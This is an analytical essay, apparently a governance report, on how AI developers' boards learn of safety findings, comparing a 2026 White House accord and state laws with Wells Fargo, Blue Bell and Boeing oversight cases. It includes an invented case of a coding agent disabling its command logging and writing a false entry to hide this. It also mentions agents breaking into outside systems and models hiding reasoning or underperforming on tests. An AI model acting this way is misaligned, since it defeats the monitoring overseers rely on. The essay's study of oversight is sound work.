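President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign. The accord fits on one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits.

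The first layer consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team then makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

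The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It must oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from those teams and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This clause is the most useful one for directors in any of the five instruments. The European code lets a council take the place of a board committee, and the state laws give directors mainly a summary of staff complaints. The accord gives a committee of directors reports from the engineers, the people who check the engineers and someone outside the company. If one report left out a bad result, another might include it. The first layer also covers training, when the early warnings of the Hugging Face attack appeared, and unintended access to other systems, which California's definition of an incident largely omits.

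However, the clause doesn't specify what triggers a report or set a deadline for one. One long report a year to a committee would satisfy its wording. The accord also doesn't require an owner for each unit. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so "operating as intended" may mean something different at each company. A lenient auditor could confirm that weak controls were operating as intended.

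The accord is also voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports. The phrase "morally binding" that accompanied the signing adds no legal force. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that Congress is considering a bill with many of the same principles, the FRONTIER Act, and that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. Validation would at least make it harder for a developer to satisfy the third layer by hiring a friendly consultant.

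The companies have since agreed on some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement.

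Reviewing compliance is a smaller job than the one in the September text, where the committee oversees the controls and makes sure problems get fixed. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have only a month before the committee meets, which is too little time to test much, so the committee will probably hear about plans at its first meeting.

Anthropic already has a committee suitable for the accord. Google and Meta name none in their frameworks, so they would have to say which directors are responsible. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers than the accord calls for, but it may not count as a committee of the board that runs the business because it belongs to the foundation.

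The accord doesn't mention Delaware's duty of oversight, but it might affect directors' behaviour through that law. A committee that has received an auditor's written warning can't easily claim later that it didn't know, which could matter under the duty. Still, nobody can sue under the accord to make a committee meet, and a page of promises in September may not reform companies that ignored their own monitoring in June.

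### One finding under all five instruments

In this example, the invented company has signed both the European code and the accord and is large enough for all three state laws to apply. Its laboratory has trained a model that it hasn't released. The phone division uses the model internally as a coding agent.

On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer in the phone division discovers that the agent has switched off the program that records its commands, then written a false entry to make the program look as if it were still running. This happened during ordinary work, not in a test. Nobody was hurt, and the agent didn't leave the company's network.

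The table is based on the assumption that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident much as California does. Its dates for the state governments apply only if the finding meets that definition.

| Instrument | Who outside must hear, and by when | Which directors must hear, and by when | Owner required in the phone division? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The AI Office, by 6 March if this is a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise no incident deadline | The committee or council that oversees risk; no deadline | Yes, if the company follows the code's suggested arrangement |
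| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March | All directors not accused in the report, by 30 June at the latest, but only if a covered employee used the anonymous channel | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The state, by 4 March | No quarterly report of staff concerns | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A state agency and the attorney general, by 4 March | Directors receive a quarterly summary, but only if staff used the anonymous channel | No |
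| White House accord | Nobody | The independent board committee; no deadline | No |

The June date applies if the company had already shared its first-quarter reports in February, because it could then wait until the last day of the second quarter. That is nearly four months after officials in New York and Illinois had heard, so a director might learn of the finding from a state official.

Even that late date applies only if the engineer used the anonymous channel, because the quarterly duty to inform the directors doesn't cover other reports. If she openly tells her manager, as most people would, the directors might never hear about it. She may not even be a covered employee, since she builds phone software.

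The agent deceived its developer and undermined monitoring, which fits most of California's fourth category. Everything in the state column depends on whether this demonstrated a *materially increased* catastrophic risk. The phone division has seen one odd log entry and might reasonably call it a glitch. The laboratory may have watched the same model hide its reasoning in three earlier tests and would see the entry quite differently. Neither unit has enough information to decide alone, and if the phone division decides first, the laboratory may never learn that a decision was needed.

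A company shouldn't let the unit that made a finding decide whether the law requires a report to the state. Whoever decides needs to see the records of every unit that has used the model, preferably on the first day. If that person concludes that no report is due, the board committee should still get a short note of the reasons, because an independent director can usefully question a close decision not to tell a government.

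### Duties that fall on a company, not on a unit

The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model (OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for example), the state laws on the developer, and the accord on each signatory. Each of these is a company or another legal entity, so a company cannot escape liability by blaming one of its teams.

It also means that a company can comply without naming an owner for any unit. One framework on the website, one compliance officer and one address for incident reports would satisfy most of the state duties. In the example, the phone division could assume that the laboratory would report a fault in the laboratory's model, while the laboratory assumed that the phone division would report an incident on the phone division's computers. If neither reported it, the company would be in breach, but no individual would have failed to do an assigned job.

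The choice of entity can also determine which directors receive the reports. SB 53 requires a large developer to share reports quarterly with its officers and directors. In a corporate group, the developer may be a subsidiary, and the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are often executives of the group. The company could satisfy the wording by sharing every report with those executives and none with the outside directors of the listed parent. California counts affiliates when deciding whether a developer is large enough for the heavier duties, but it doesn't require the quarterly report to go to the affiliates' boards.

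Crowell & Moring notes that in 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. These disclosures would show shareholders which board is responsible, but not how quickly a safety finding reaches it.

A company could close most of these gaps with a short internal rule. The rule would make one person in each unit responsible for passing on, within a few hours, anything that might start a legal deadline. It would also require that the parent company's safety committee get a copy of every incident report on the day it goes to a government. The committee could read every report, because there would be few under the present definitions, which would probably exclude most of OpenAI's agent incidents.

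## Wells Fargo: a board that learned late of one division's problem

Banks have worked with risk officers, risk committees and demanding regulators for much longer than AI developers have, yet bad news still sometimes fails to reach their boards. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct, which included opening accounts customers hadn't asked for. The misconduct was in one division, the Community Bank, which ran the branches. The bank's directors learned the total on 8 September 2016, when Wells Fargo settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney.

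Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes in detail how this happened. Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and their law firm held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. But the directors weren't neutral, since Stephen Sanger, who led the group, had been the lead independent director, and Enrique Hernandez had chaired the board's risk committee. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, declined an interview. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report mostly ignored the board's own part in the scandal. The dismissal figures come from company records, so they are more reliable than the directors' judgments about who misled whom.

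### A division with its own risk staff

The Community Bank set ambitious sales goals and ranked its branches and employees against them. Managers called the goals "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Some employees tried to meet the goals by opening accounts without customers' permission, then moving the customers' money into them so the accounts looked used. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that might fit this pattern.

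Wells Fargo's managers applied their saying "run it like you own it" to risk as well as to business. Each division had its own risk and personnel staff. Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, reported to Tolstedt and only secondarily to the corporate risk staff. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for the whole bank, could raise a problem with the chief executive or the board but couldn't order a division to change anything. He also depended on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew about her division.

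Managers had sensible reasons for this structure. They thought that people close to the customers made better decisions, and they credited the structure with bringing the bank through the 2008 financial crisis in fairly good shape. An AI research team could make the same case for running its own safety tests, and would often be right about the tests. But the structure left Russ Anderson to tell people outside her division about problems that would embarrass her own boss.

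### What the division passed upward

In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. After he attended a meeting of her managers that September, Tolstedt called Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin. Loughlin told Stevens the instruction was ridiculous, but three years later the two had much the same conversation. When corporate risk staff complained that a draft presentation left out the current state of the problem, Russ Anderson wrote to a colleague that she would rather cover it verbally, because regulators could read the slides.

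Some information did reach the board. Before 2014 the audit committee received quarterly papers, including a report of 50 to 150 pages, that mentioned sales misconduct alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. Senior managers also sent the board a quarterly list of typically 20 to 40 top risks, which didn't include sales misconduct. The Los Angeles Times reported on the problem in late 2013, and in February 2014 managers began rating it a "high" risk. In December 2014 Loughlin told Hernandez that there was a "good story" about sales practices, but that he didn't think the committee wanted to hear good stories. Hernandez replied that the committee wanted to hear about sales practices anyway. In early 2015 managers lowered the risk rating to "medium" because they thought the situation was improving.

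In May 2015 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, and the risk committee asked how many people the division had dismissed in total. A draft presentation included the figure that about 1% of employees in the branch network had lost their jobs over sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014. People from the division and the legal department then deleted the figure during a phone call. None of the participants investigators interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had attacked the figure as unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

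The yearly totals below include resignations, and the bank's two counts for 2014 differ slightly.

| Date | What directors heard | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2015 | 230 dismissals | The totals of 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014 |
| May 2016 | 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015 | Earlier years |
| 8 September 2016 | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 | Anyone the bank hadn't caught |

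The figure of 230 was accurate but covered only one investigation, which had started in Southern California and used a high threshold for one of the offences, 50 suspicious changes to customers' phone numbers in three months. The directors had asked for a total, but 230 was only about an eleventh of the total for those two years. They left the meeting thinking that the problem was largely confined to Southern California. Loughlin, who had heard a figure of about 1,000 for 2013 at a management meeting a year earlier, might have corrected them, but he was on holiday. The directors later conceded that they should have insisted on concrete plans, with figures to track progress.

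### One offender at a time

When a case came up, the bank usually dismissed the employee and looked no further. In August 2004 a manager in internal investigations wrote a memo reporting that cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that employees felt they couldn't reach their goals without cheating. The memo recommended reducing or dropping the goals, but Wells Fargo did not drop them until 2016. It went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and the division's personnel staff, among others, and apparently no higher.

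Other departments each dealt with their own part of the problem. Personnel staff had records of nearly every case but no way to combine them. Lawyers weighed the likely cost of each lawsuit, which was small. Auditors checked whether the division caught and dismissed offenders. Because it did, they rated its controls "effective", and each new dismissal supported that rating.

AI developers can make the same mistake when they catch an agent outside its test environment. Google partly did so after Gemini's break-ins, when it concluded that its safety checks had worked.

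John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, took the 1% figure as good news, since it seemed to show that 99% of employees were behaving well. But it covered only the people the bank had caught. It was also a yearly rate in a workforce with high turnover, so the share of employees who cheated at some point was higher.

### What the Federal Reserve required

According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had no effective firm-wide risk framework, which had kept serious problems from being properly escalated to the board. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size until it improved. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018) calls the action unprecedented.

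The bank had 60 days to submit plans that included defined risk limits, better risk data, and a system for identifying, adding up and escalating risks. Staff who monitored compliance and operational risk had to be independent of the divisions, with their own reporting lines to the chief risk officer and to the board or one of its committees. Outside experts had to review the changes after the bank made them and again after they became routine. AI developers could usefully copy the second review, because a new escalation procedure will probably work well in the month after a scandal even if it later lapses.

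Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them. The Federal Reserve also wrote to Sanger that his performance as lead independent director had not met its expectations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also regulates Wells Fargo's national bank. OCC (2018) found that the bank lacked effective first and second lines of defence (the business units and the staff who challenge them) and that it reported inadequately to the board. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* later accused Tolstedt and Russ Anderson, as well as the former general counsel and two former audit executives.

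The first outside review was due by September 2018, but the Federal Reserve (2025) did not lift the growth limit until 3 June 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026. Wells Fargo had a strong commercial reason to finish sooner, so the delay suggests that a large company finds it very hard to rebuild its reporting lines once it has grown with the old ones in place. An AI developer with three or four model-building units could rebuild its reporting lines much more easily now.

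### Limits for each unit, and the problem of counting

A board can act earlier on one division's problem if it has decided in advance how much of that problem it will accept. Under "heightened standards" that the OCC adopted in 2014, a large bank writes down its risk appetite, sets limits for its front-line units and decides beforehand when and how staff must tell the board that a unit has exceeded a limit. In December, OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for the standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which Wells Fargo would still meet. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) points out that most large banks could then choose a framework that suits them.

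The Community Bank already tracked a suitable measure, the share of new accounts into which customers put money. This fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers could lose pay if their rate fell below 85%. If the board had adopted 85% as a limit for the whole division and required any breach to be reported, directors would have heard about the problem before the newspapers did. However, some employees said they had moved customers' money into new accounts because only accounts containing money counted towards their goals. A limit can therefore encourage people to manipulate the measure. A team building an AI model could do this by training it on material that resembles a safety test, and a model might also underperform on purpose.

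A more basic objection is that banks can count their losses and AI developers can't. Dismissals at Wells Fargo fell from 1,327 in 2014 to 960 in 2015. If the cases were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 48 (the square root of the sum of the two totals). The drop of 367 was therefore real, although it might have reflected less effort to catch people as well as less cheating.

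Severe AI incidents are far too rare for this. Take the invented company from the opening section, whose five units each had a 0.8% chance per year of a severe incident. To show with 95% confidence that a unit's risk is no higher than 0.8%, the company would need about 373 unit-years without an incident, because 0.992³⁷³ ≈ 0.05. With five units that would take about 75 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before then. Capability scores don't solve this problem, because experts can disagree about which score is dangerous, and OpenAI calls one of its thresholds for Critical biological ability preliminary.

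So a board can't simply apply a bank's limits on loan defaults to severe AI incidents, but it can set limits on events that are common enough to count, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, test attacks getting past the safeguards, or repairs running late. OpenAI's review of its own agents has already found many events that could be counted. Nobody knows how many such events to expect for each catastrophe, and a low count wouldn't prove that a unit is safe, but a unit whose count doubles should explain the increase. A board can also set limits that need no statistics. For example, it can decide to accept no break-ins at other organisations, so that a single case requires a report.

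The Wells Fargo case also suggests that better counting would not be enough to solve the problem. The bank had usable counts for years, and its managers ignored them, took them as good news or deleted them from a presentation. The counts did eventually help settle the argument, but an argument about a capability score may never be settled, and a manager who wants to leave the score out could always use the dispute as an excuse. A developer could let people dispute a finding but not remove it, so that directors receive the figure and the objection together. Under such a rule, Russ Anderson could have explained to the committee why she distrusted the 1%, and Hernandez could have asked the investigators to reply.

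### Direct access for the chief risk officer

Under the OCC's standards, the chief risk officer and the chief auditor have unrestricted access to the board, and the head of a front-line unit may not supervise either of them. A Federal Reserve rule for large banking groups also requires the chief risk officer to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. A risk officer can therefore call a director about one alarming test without first counting losses.

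Access to the board probably wouldn't have been enough at Wells Fargo. Loughlin already had it, and by April 2014 he had heard that the division had dismissed about 1,000 people in a year, but directors didn't see accurate totals until May 2016. In the meantime he had come to believe the division was fixing the problem, presumably in part because of what it told him. A chief risk officer also needs independent information, which is easier to get if the risk staff inside each unit report to the risk officer rather than to the unit's head. Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees to its central risk organisation in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017.

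At Meta, the director of alignment and risk reports to Alexandr Wang, who leads the division that builds the models, much as Russ Anderson reported to Tolstedt. This exposes the director to the same pressure, though there is no sign that the director has hidden anything. Meta could keep its safety testers next to the engineers, where they learn the most, and have an executive outside Wang's division hire them, set their pay and hear their findings first. That executive should also meet the independent directors regularly without Wang or Mark Zuckerberg in the room. Engineers might talk less freely to testers who work for someone outside the division, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than having a board that hears only from Wang.

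### Records that several units can share

In the 2008 crisis, many banks couldn't quickly work out how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower failed, because their units kept records in different ways. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, responded in 2013 with principles called BCBS 239. Under these principles, banks should use common definitions and systems so that they can produce accurate, complete and timely totals for the whole group. The committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, adds no new requirements but says the principles still stand and apply to subsidiaries as well as groups.

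Banks have found the principles hard to follow. The Basel Committee (2023) reported that all 31 large banks it reviewed needed more work to reach or keep full compliance. Only two fully complied, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The average compliance score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.03 between 2019 and 2022.

Wells Fargo's category of "sales integrity" cases covered both employees who took credit for a colleague's referral and employees who opened accounts in customers' names without their consent. Cases involving a lack of consent made up 39% of the allegations from 2008 to early 2016, but many people at the bank, including its lawyers, thought of the whole category as staff cheating on their bonuses, with little harm to customers. OpenAI caused a similar problem by describing its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal as a "security vulnerability".

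The counting objection applies to only part of BCBS 239. An AI developer can't total its units' verbal ratings as a bank totals loans, but it can get much of the benefit without adding anything up. If every unit recorded the base model involved in an incident, what the model did, which safeguard failed and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, someone could find every incident involving one model in a few minutes. Two matching entries from different units might be enough to justify a call to the board. Most AI developers are also young companies without the decades of incompatible systems that large banks have to connect, so they could start with one page of definitions.

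### A map of who answers for what

At Wells Fargo, several people thought that policing sales misconduct was somebody else's job. The chief operational risk officer left it to the divisions, the lawyers, the personnel staff and the auditors. The auditors left the causes of the misconduct to the division. Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the division's sales goals, didn't think policing misconduct was his job. A 2014 policy gave oversight to a group in corporate risk, but nobody there became responsible for it until 2015.

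Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to prevent this. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. Regulators approve senior managers' appointments and can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In July 2025 the British authorities proposed simplifying the regime.

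A map like this is one of the easiest banking practices for an AI developer to adopt, because it doesn't depend on counting losses or agreeing on a capability score. It would be most useful where one unit modifies another's model. The company would have to record whether the laboratory or the product division is responsible for the modified version, and update the name when the responsibility changed. Meta has already named an executive responsible for advanced models across the company, but a map would also list the people below him.

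A voluntary map would be weaker than the British one because no regulator would approve or penalise the managers. The board would have to enforce it, mainly through pay and dismissal. Wells Fargo's board cancelled about $66 million of Tolstedt's share awards and options, but only after the scandal became public.

Personal penalties can also discourage managers from finding out what is happening in their units. A developer can reduce that danger by treating a manager who reports a problem early much better than one who conceals it. Wells Fargo's board tried to make this distinction in February 2017. It dismissed four of the division's senior managers, including Russ Anderson and Raphaelson, and gave credit to others who had made a reasonable effort to raise their concerns.

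## Boeing and Blue Bell: when directors must have a safety reporting system

Wells Fargo's board had a risk committee that asked the question, but managers misled it. When directors never set up a way to hear about a serious danger, Delaware's duty of oversight lets shareholders sue them, on the company's behalf, for the losses that followed. Most of these suits fail. Two that survived an early challenge concerned the safety of Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's aircraft.

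### Caremark and the duty to try

In the early 1990s, federal investigators accused Caremark, an American health care company, of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Caremark paid about $250 million in fines and repayments, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. The case, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, came before Allen (1996), the head of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes. He had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, not whether the directors were liable. He approved the settlement and thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached any duty, because Caremark had an ethics manual, a confidential hotline and audits that reached a board committee.

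A 1963 ruling had excused directors from running "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had some cause for suspicion. Allen read that ruling narrowly. In his view, directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. They can decide how detailed it should be, and he accepted that even a well-designed system will miss some violations.

The Caremark settlement is relevant to companies with several units. Caremark had about 7,000 employees and 90 branches under decentralised management. It agreed that the executive in charge of each business segment would also be that segment's compliance officer and would report twice a year to a committee of four directors, which would report to the full board on every segment. Allen didn't find these changes very significant, since a similar committee already existed. Still, they gave each unit a named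 risk owner and a route to the board, which is more than most AI developers' published policies do. The weakness is that each risk owner also ran the business being checked.

The Delaware Supreme Court gave the doctrine its present form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness or a poor system isn't enough. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million over breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, but the court dismissed the claim because the bank's board had put many compliance procedures in place.

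### What Blue Bell's directors didn't hear

Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria bacteria killed three people. A shareholder sued, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that he was really complaining about how well the company's controls had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). When deciding whether to dismiss a case, judges assume that the complaint's specific allegations are true, so the ruling allowed the suit to proceed but did not find anyone liable.

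According to the complaint, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the minutes of the 2014 board meetings record no discussion of listeria. A manager did tell the directors about a favourable report from the Texas environmental agency in April 2014, and about a successful outside sanitation audit in September. In February 2015 the board met six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of contaminated samples, and again didn't discuss the problem. The directors first heard about the listeria problem two days after a recall had begun.

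Strine relied mainly on the fact that Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for it at board meetings and no rule that managers had to report on it to the board. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, outside audits and frequent government inspections. Strine answered that these showed only that managers were nominally following the rules, not that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer could have the same problem if its managers filed every incident report that California requires but never sent one to the directors.

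Blue Bell was privately held (Foley, *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*), so the duty also covers private companies.

### Boeing before and after the first crash

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders argued that the directors had no system for hearing about aircraft safety, and had then ignored the first crash. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the claim to proceed on both grounds. Like Strine, she ruled before trial, based on allegations and on documents the two sides had submitted.

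None of the five committees of Boeing's board was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. Employees could take concerns to a Safety Review Board, but like the Deployment Safety Board at Microsoft and OpenAI, it was not a board of directors. Middle managers ran it, and it had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Some complaints of this kind reached senior management, but none reached the board.

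Unlike the invented company with five units, Boeing combined risk reports from all its business units. Staff compiled a list of the main risks once a year, and the audit committee reviewed it and reported on it to the board. But the process concentrated on production and finance. A company can therefore combine reports from all its divisions and still miss its most serious danger because nobody has asked the divisions about it.

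After the first crash, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, told the directors that the aircraft was safe.

| Date | What the directors heard or did |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | First crash |
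| 5 November | Muilenburg sends them a half-page email about it |
| 23 November | Muilenburg and other executives brief them on an optional call, with no minutes |
| 16–17 December | They spend five minutes on a legal memo that includes the crash |
| 25 February 2019 | They postpone any internal investigation |
| 10 March | Second crash |
| 28–29 April | They discuss the 737 MAX for more than two hours |

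The directors' own words helped the shareholders. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later reminded a colleague that at Medtronic, a medical device company where both had been directors, every board meeting had begun with product safety. Zurn treated this as evidence that the directors knew what a board ought to do. This result is uncomfortable because Collins was one of the few people trying to improve matters, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that he should have raised his concerns by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

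Boeing's board agreed to settle the case before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. That is very large for an oversight claim, but only about 1% of what the crisis had cost Boeing, which the company estimated in 2020 at $22.5 billion or more. The claim belonged to Boeing, so the settlement was meant to compensate the company, not the families of the dead.

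### Officers must report upward too

Managers at Blue Bell and Boeing had information that the directors lacked. In January 2023, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that managers have a duty to pass such information on. David Fairhurst, the company's former head of personnel, had argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight. Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* describes how Laster rejected this argument and refused to dismiss the claim. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) calls the ruling a clarification of existing law, since many lawyers had long assumed that officers owed such a duty.

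According to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems within their own areas of responsibility. If they see a warning that the company is being harmed, they must deal with it or report it upward. Like directors, they are liable only for bad faith.

This duty could matter more than the directors' duty for a company with several model-building units, because it applies to people much closer to the tests. It would plainly be relevant if the head of a research laboratory learned that a model had hidden its actions from monitors and deliberately concealed the result. It is less useful when a finding falls between two areas, because a product chief who thinks a fault is the laboratory's responsibility and a laboratory chief who has never heard of it may both be acting in good faith.

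The duty is also hard to enforce. A claim against an officer belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can bring the claim themselves only if they show that the directors can't judge the matter impartially. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders hadn't shown this. The claim against Fairhurst failed for a similar reason. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors on 1 March 2023. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive from Potential Caremark Liability* (2023) reports that Laster then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst in a short order. So if an officer keeps a warning from an honest board and the board doesn't sue, shareholders may be unable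 to pursue the claim themselves.

### What a safety committee changed at Boeing

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. By late October, the company had a working process for sending product safety reports to executives and directors, and employees' complaints could reach the board for the first time. Muilenburg, the CEO, began to receive detailed weekly reports of safety issues that rank-and-file engineers had discussed. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. He had an interest in blaming poor information, but if he was right, an adequate reporting system could have prevented the second crash.

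There were early signs that a new structure wouldn't be enough. A temporary committee that prepared the reforms held 18 sessions with experts, and its chairman was the only director present at more than half of them.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The following month an expert panel that the FAA had convened before the accident reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. It also questioned whether employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In June 2025 the investigators blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give factory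 workers adequate training, guidance and supervision.

One accident can't show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows how many problems it caught. But it had existed for more than four years, and the expert panel's criticisms concerned workers' decisions about whether to speak up, which come before any committee can help. A directors' committee at an AI developer would also depend on testers and engineers who think that reporting is safe and worthwhile. Delaware judges don't usually examine whether employees think so. Strine said explicitly that he was asking whether Blue Bell's board had tried to set up a system, not how effective a system had been.

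### Is model risk central to the business?

In both *Marchand* and *Boeing*, the judges expected more from directors because the danger was central to the business. Blue Bell sold little except ice cream. Severe model risk would probably count as central at Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little besides build and sell models. Lawyers for Alphabet or Meta could argue that advertising is the core of their business. But the rule can also apply to a company with several lines of business. Boeing had four segments, and commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017.

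Possible harm matters as well as revenue. According to Mondaq's *Boeing decision suggests importance of board oversight over critical risks and operations*, Zurn linked the stricter standard to consumer products that can seriously hurt customers or the wider public, even if nobody dies. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon fits that description well. But food and aircraft makers had decades of detailed regulation and well-known hazards, while experts still disagree about which AI test results indicate danger. A judge might therefore allow an AI developer's directors more room for error.

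Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state. Judges there may look to Delaware's rulings, but don't have to follow them.

A shareholder who sued after an AI disaster would probably look first for the things Blue Bell lacked. Anthropic has a board safety committee and sends its directors regular Risk Reports, so it would be hard to argue that its board had no system at all. OpenAI's safety committee should help its directors too, but it belongs to the foundation. If shareholders sued the directors of the business, a judge might have to decide whether those directors can rely on another board's committee. The directors of Alphabet and Meta would need to produce committee charters, agendas and minutes, because the companies' safety frameworks alone do little to show that findings reach the board.

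The other ground, ignoring warnings, is likely to be harder to prove against an AI developer. Suppose a directors' committee learns in April that one unit's agent reached the internet without permission, and in May that another unit's agent did the same. Both times, managers say they have fixed the problem, and the committee asks nothing further. In June an agent damages another company's systems. The directors should have asked whether the first two cases had a common cause, but trusting a plausible explanation is poor judgment at worst. Shareholders would have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Boeing's directors had a much clearer warning, a crash that killed 189 people, followed by detailed newspaper reports about the software.

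Oversight is also a problem for companies that only use AI. A law firm argues in an article on Mondaq that scattered operational controls don't satisfy the board's duty of oversight, and that boards need to see AI risk across the enterprise. The argument is at least as strong for companies that train models in several units. Judges may not accept it in full, though, because they defer to directors on how detailed a reporting system should be.

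### Harms that break no law

Many findings that worry safety testers don't involve a breach of the law. For instance, a company may legally release a model that has become better at evading monitors. In *Caremark*, Allen described directors' possible liability as covering losses from "non-compliance with applicable legal standards". On that wording, a lawful release that went badly would fall outside the duty.

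Later judges have used broader language. In *Marchand*, Strine listed operational viability and financial performance, along with legal compliance, among the things directors must monitor. In the March 2023 McDonald's ruling, Laster wrote that directors and officers can't act loyally if "they consciously ignore evidence that the corporation is suffering", as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald's Directors Dismissed* (2023). That wording doesn't depend on anyone having broken the law. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, so neither case settles how far the duty extends where no such regulations exist.

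California's SB 53 may have narrowed this gap for AI developers, because a large developer that breaks a promise in its published safety framework can now be breaking the law. The directors' duty is likely to cover more conduct when the framework is more precise, which gives the company's lawyers another reason to prefer a vague one.

Shareholders who sue must also show that the company suffered a loss. Microsoft's unreviewed chatbot test in India would have left them almost nothing to claim. The duty can influence a board worried about future suits, but shareholders can rarely enforce it until something has gone badly wrong.

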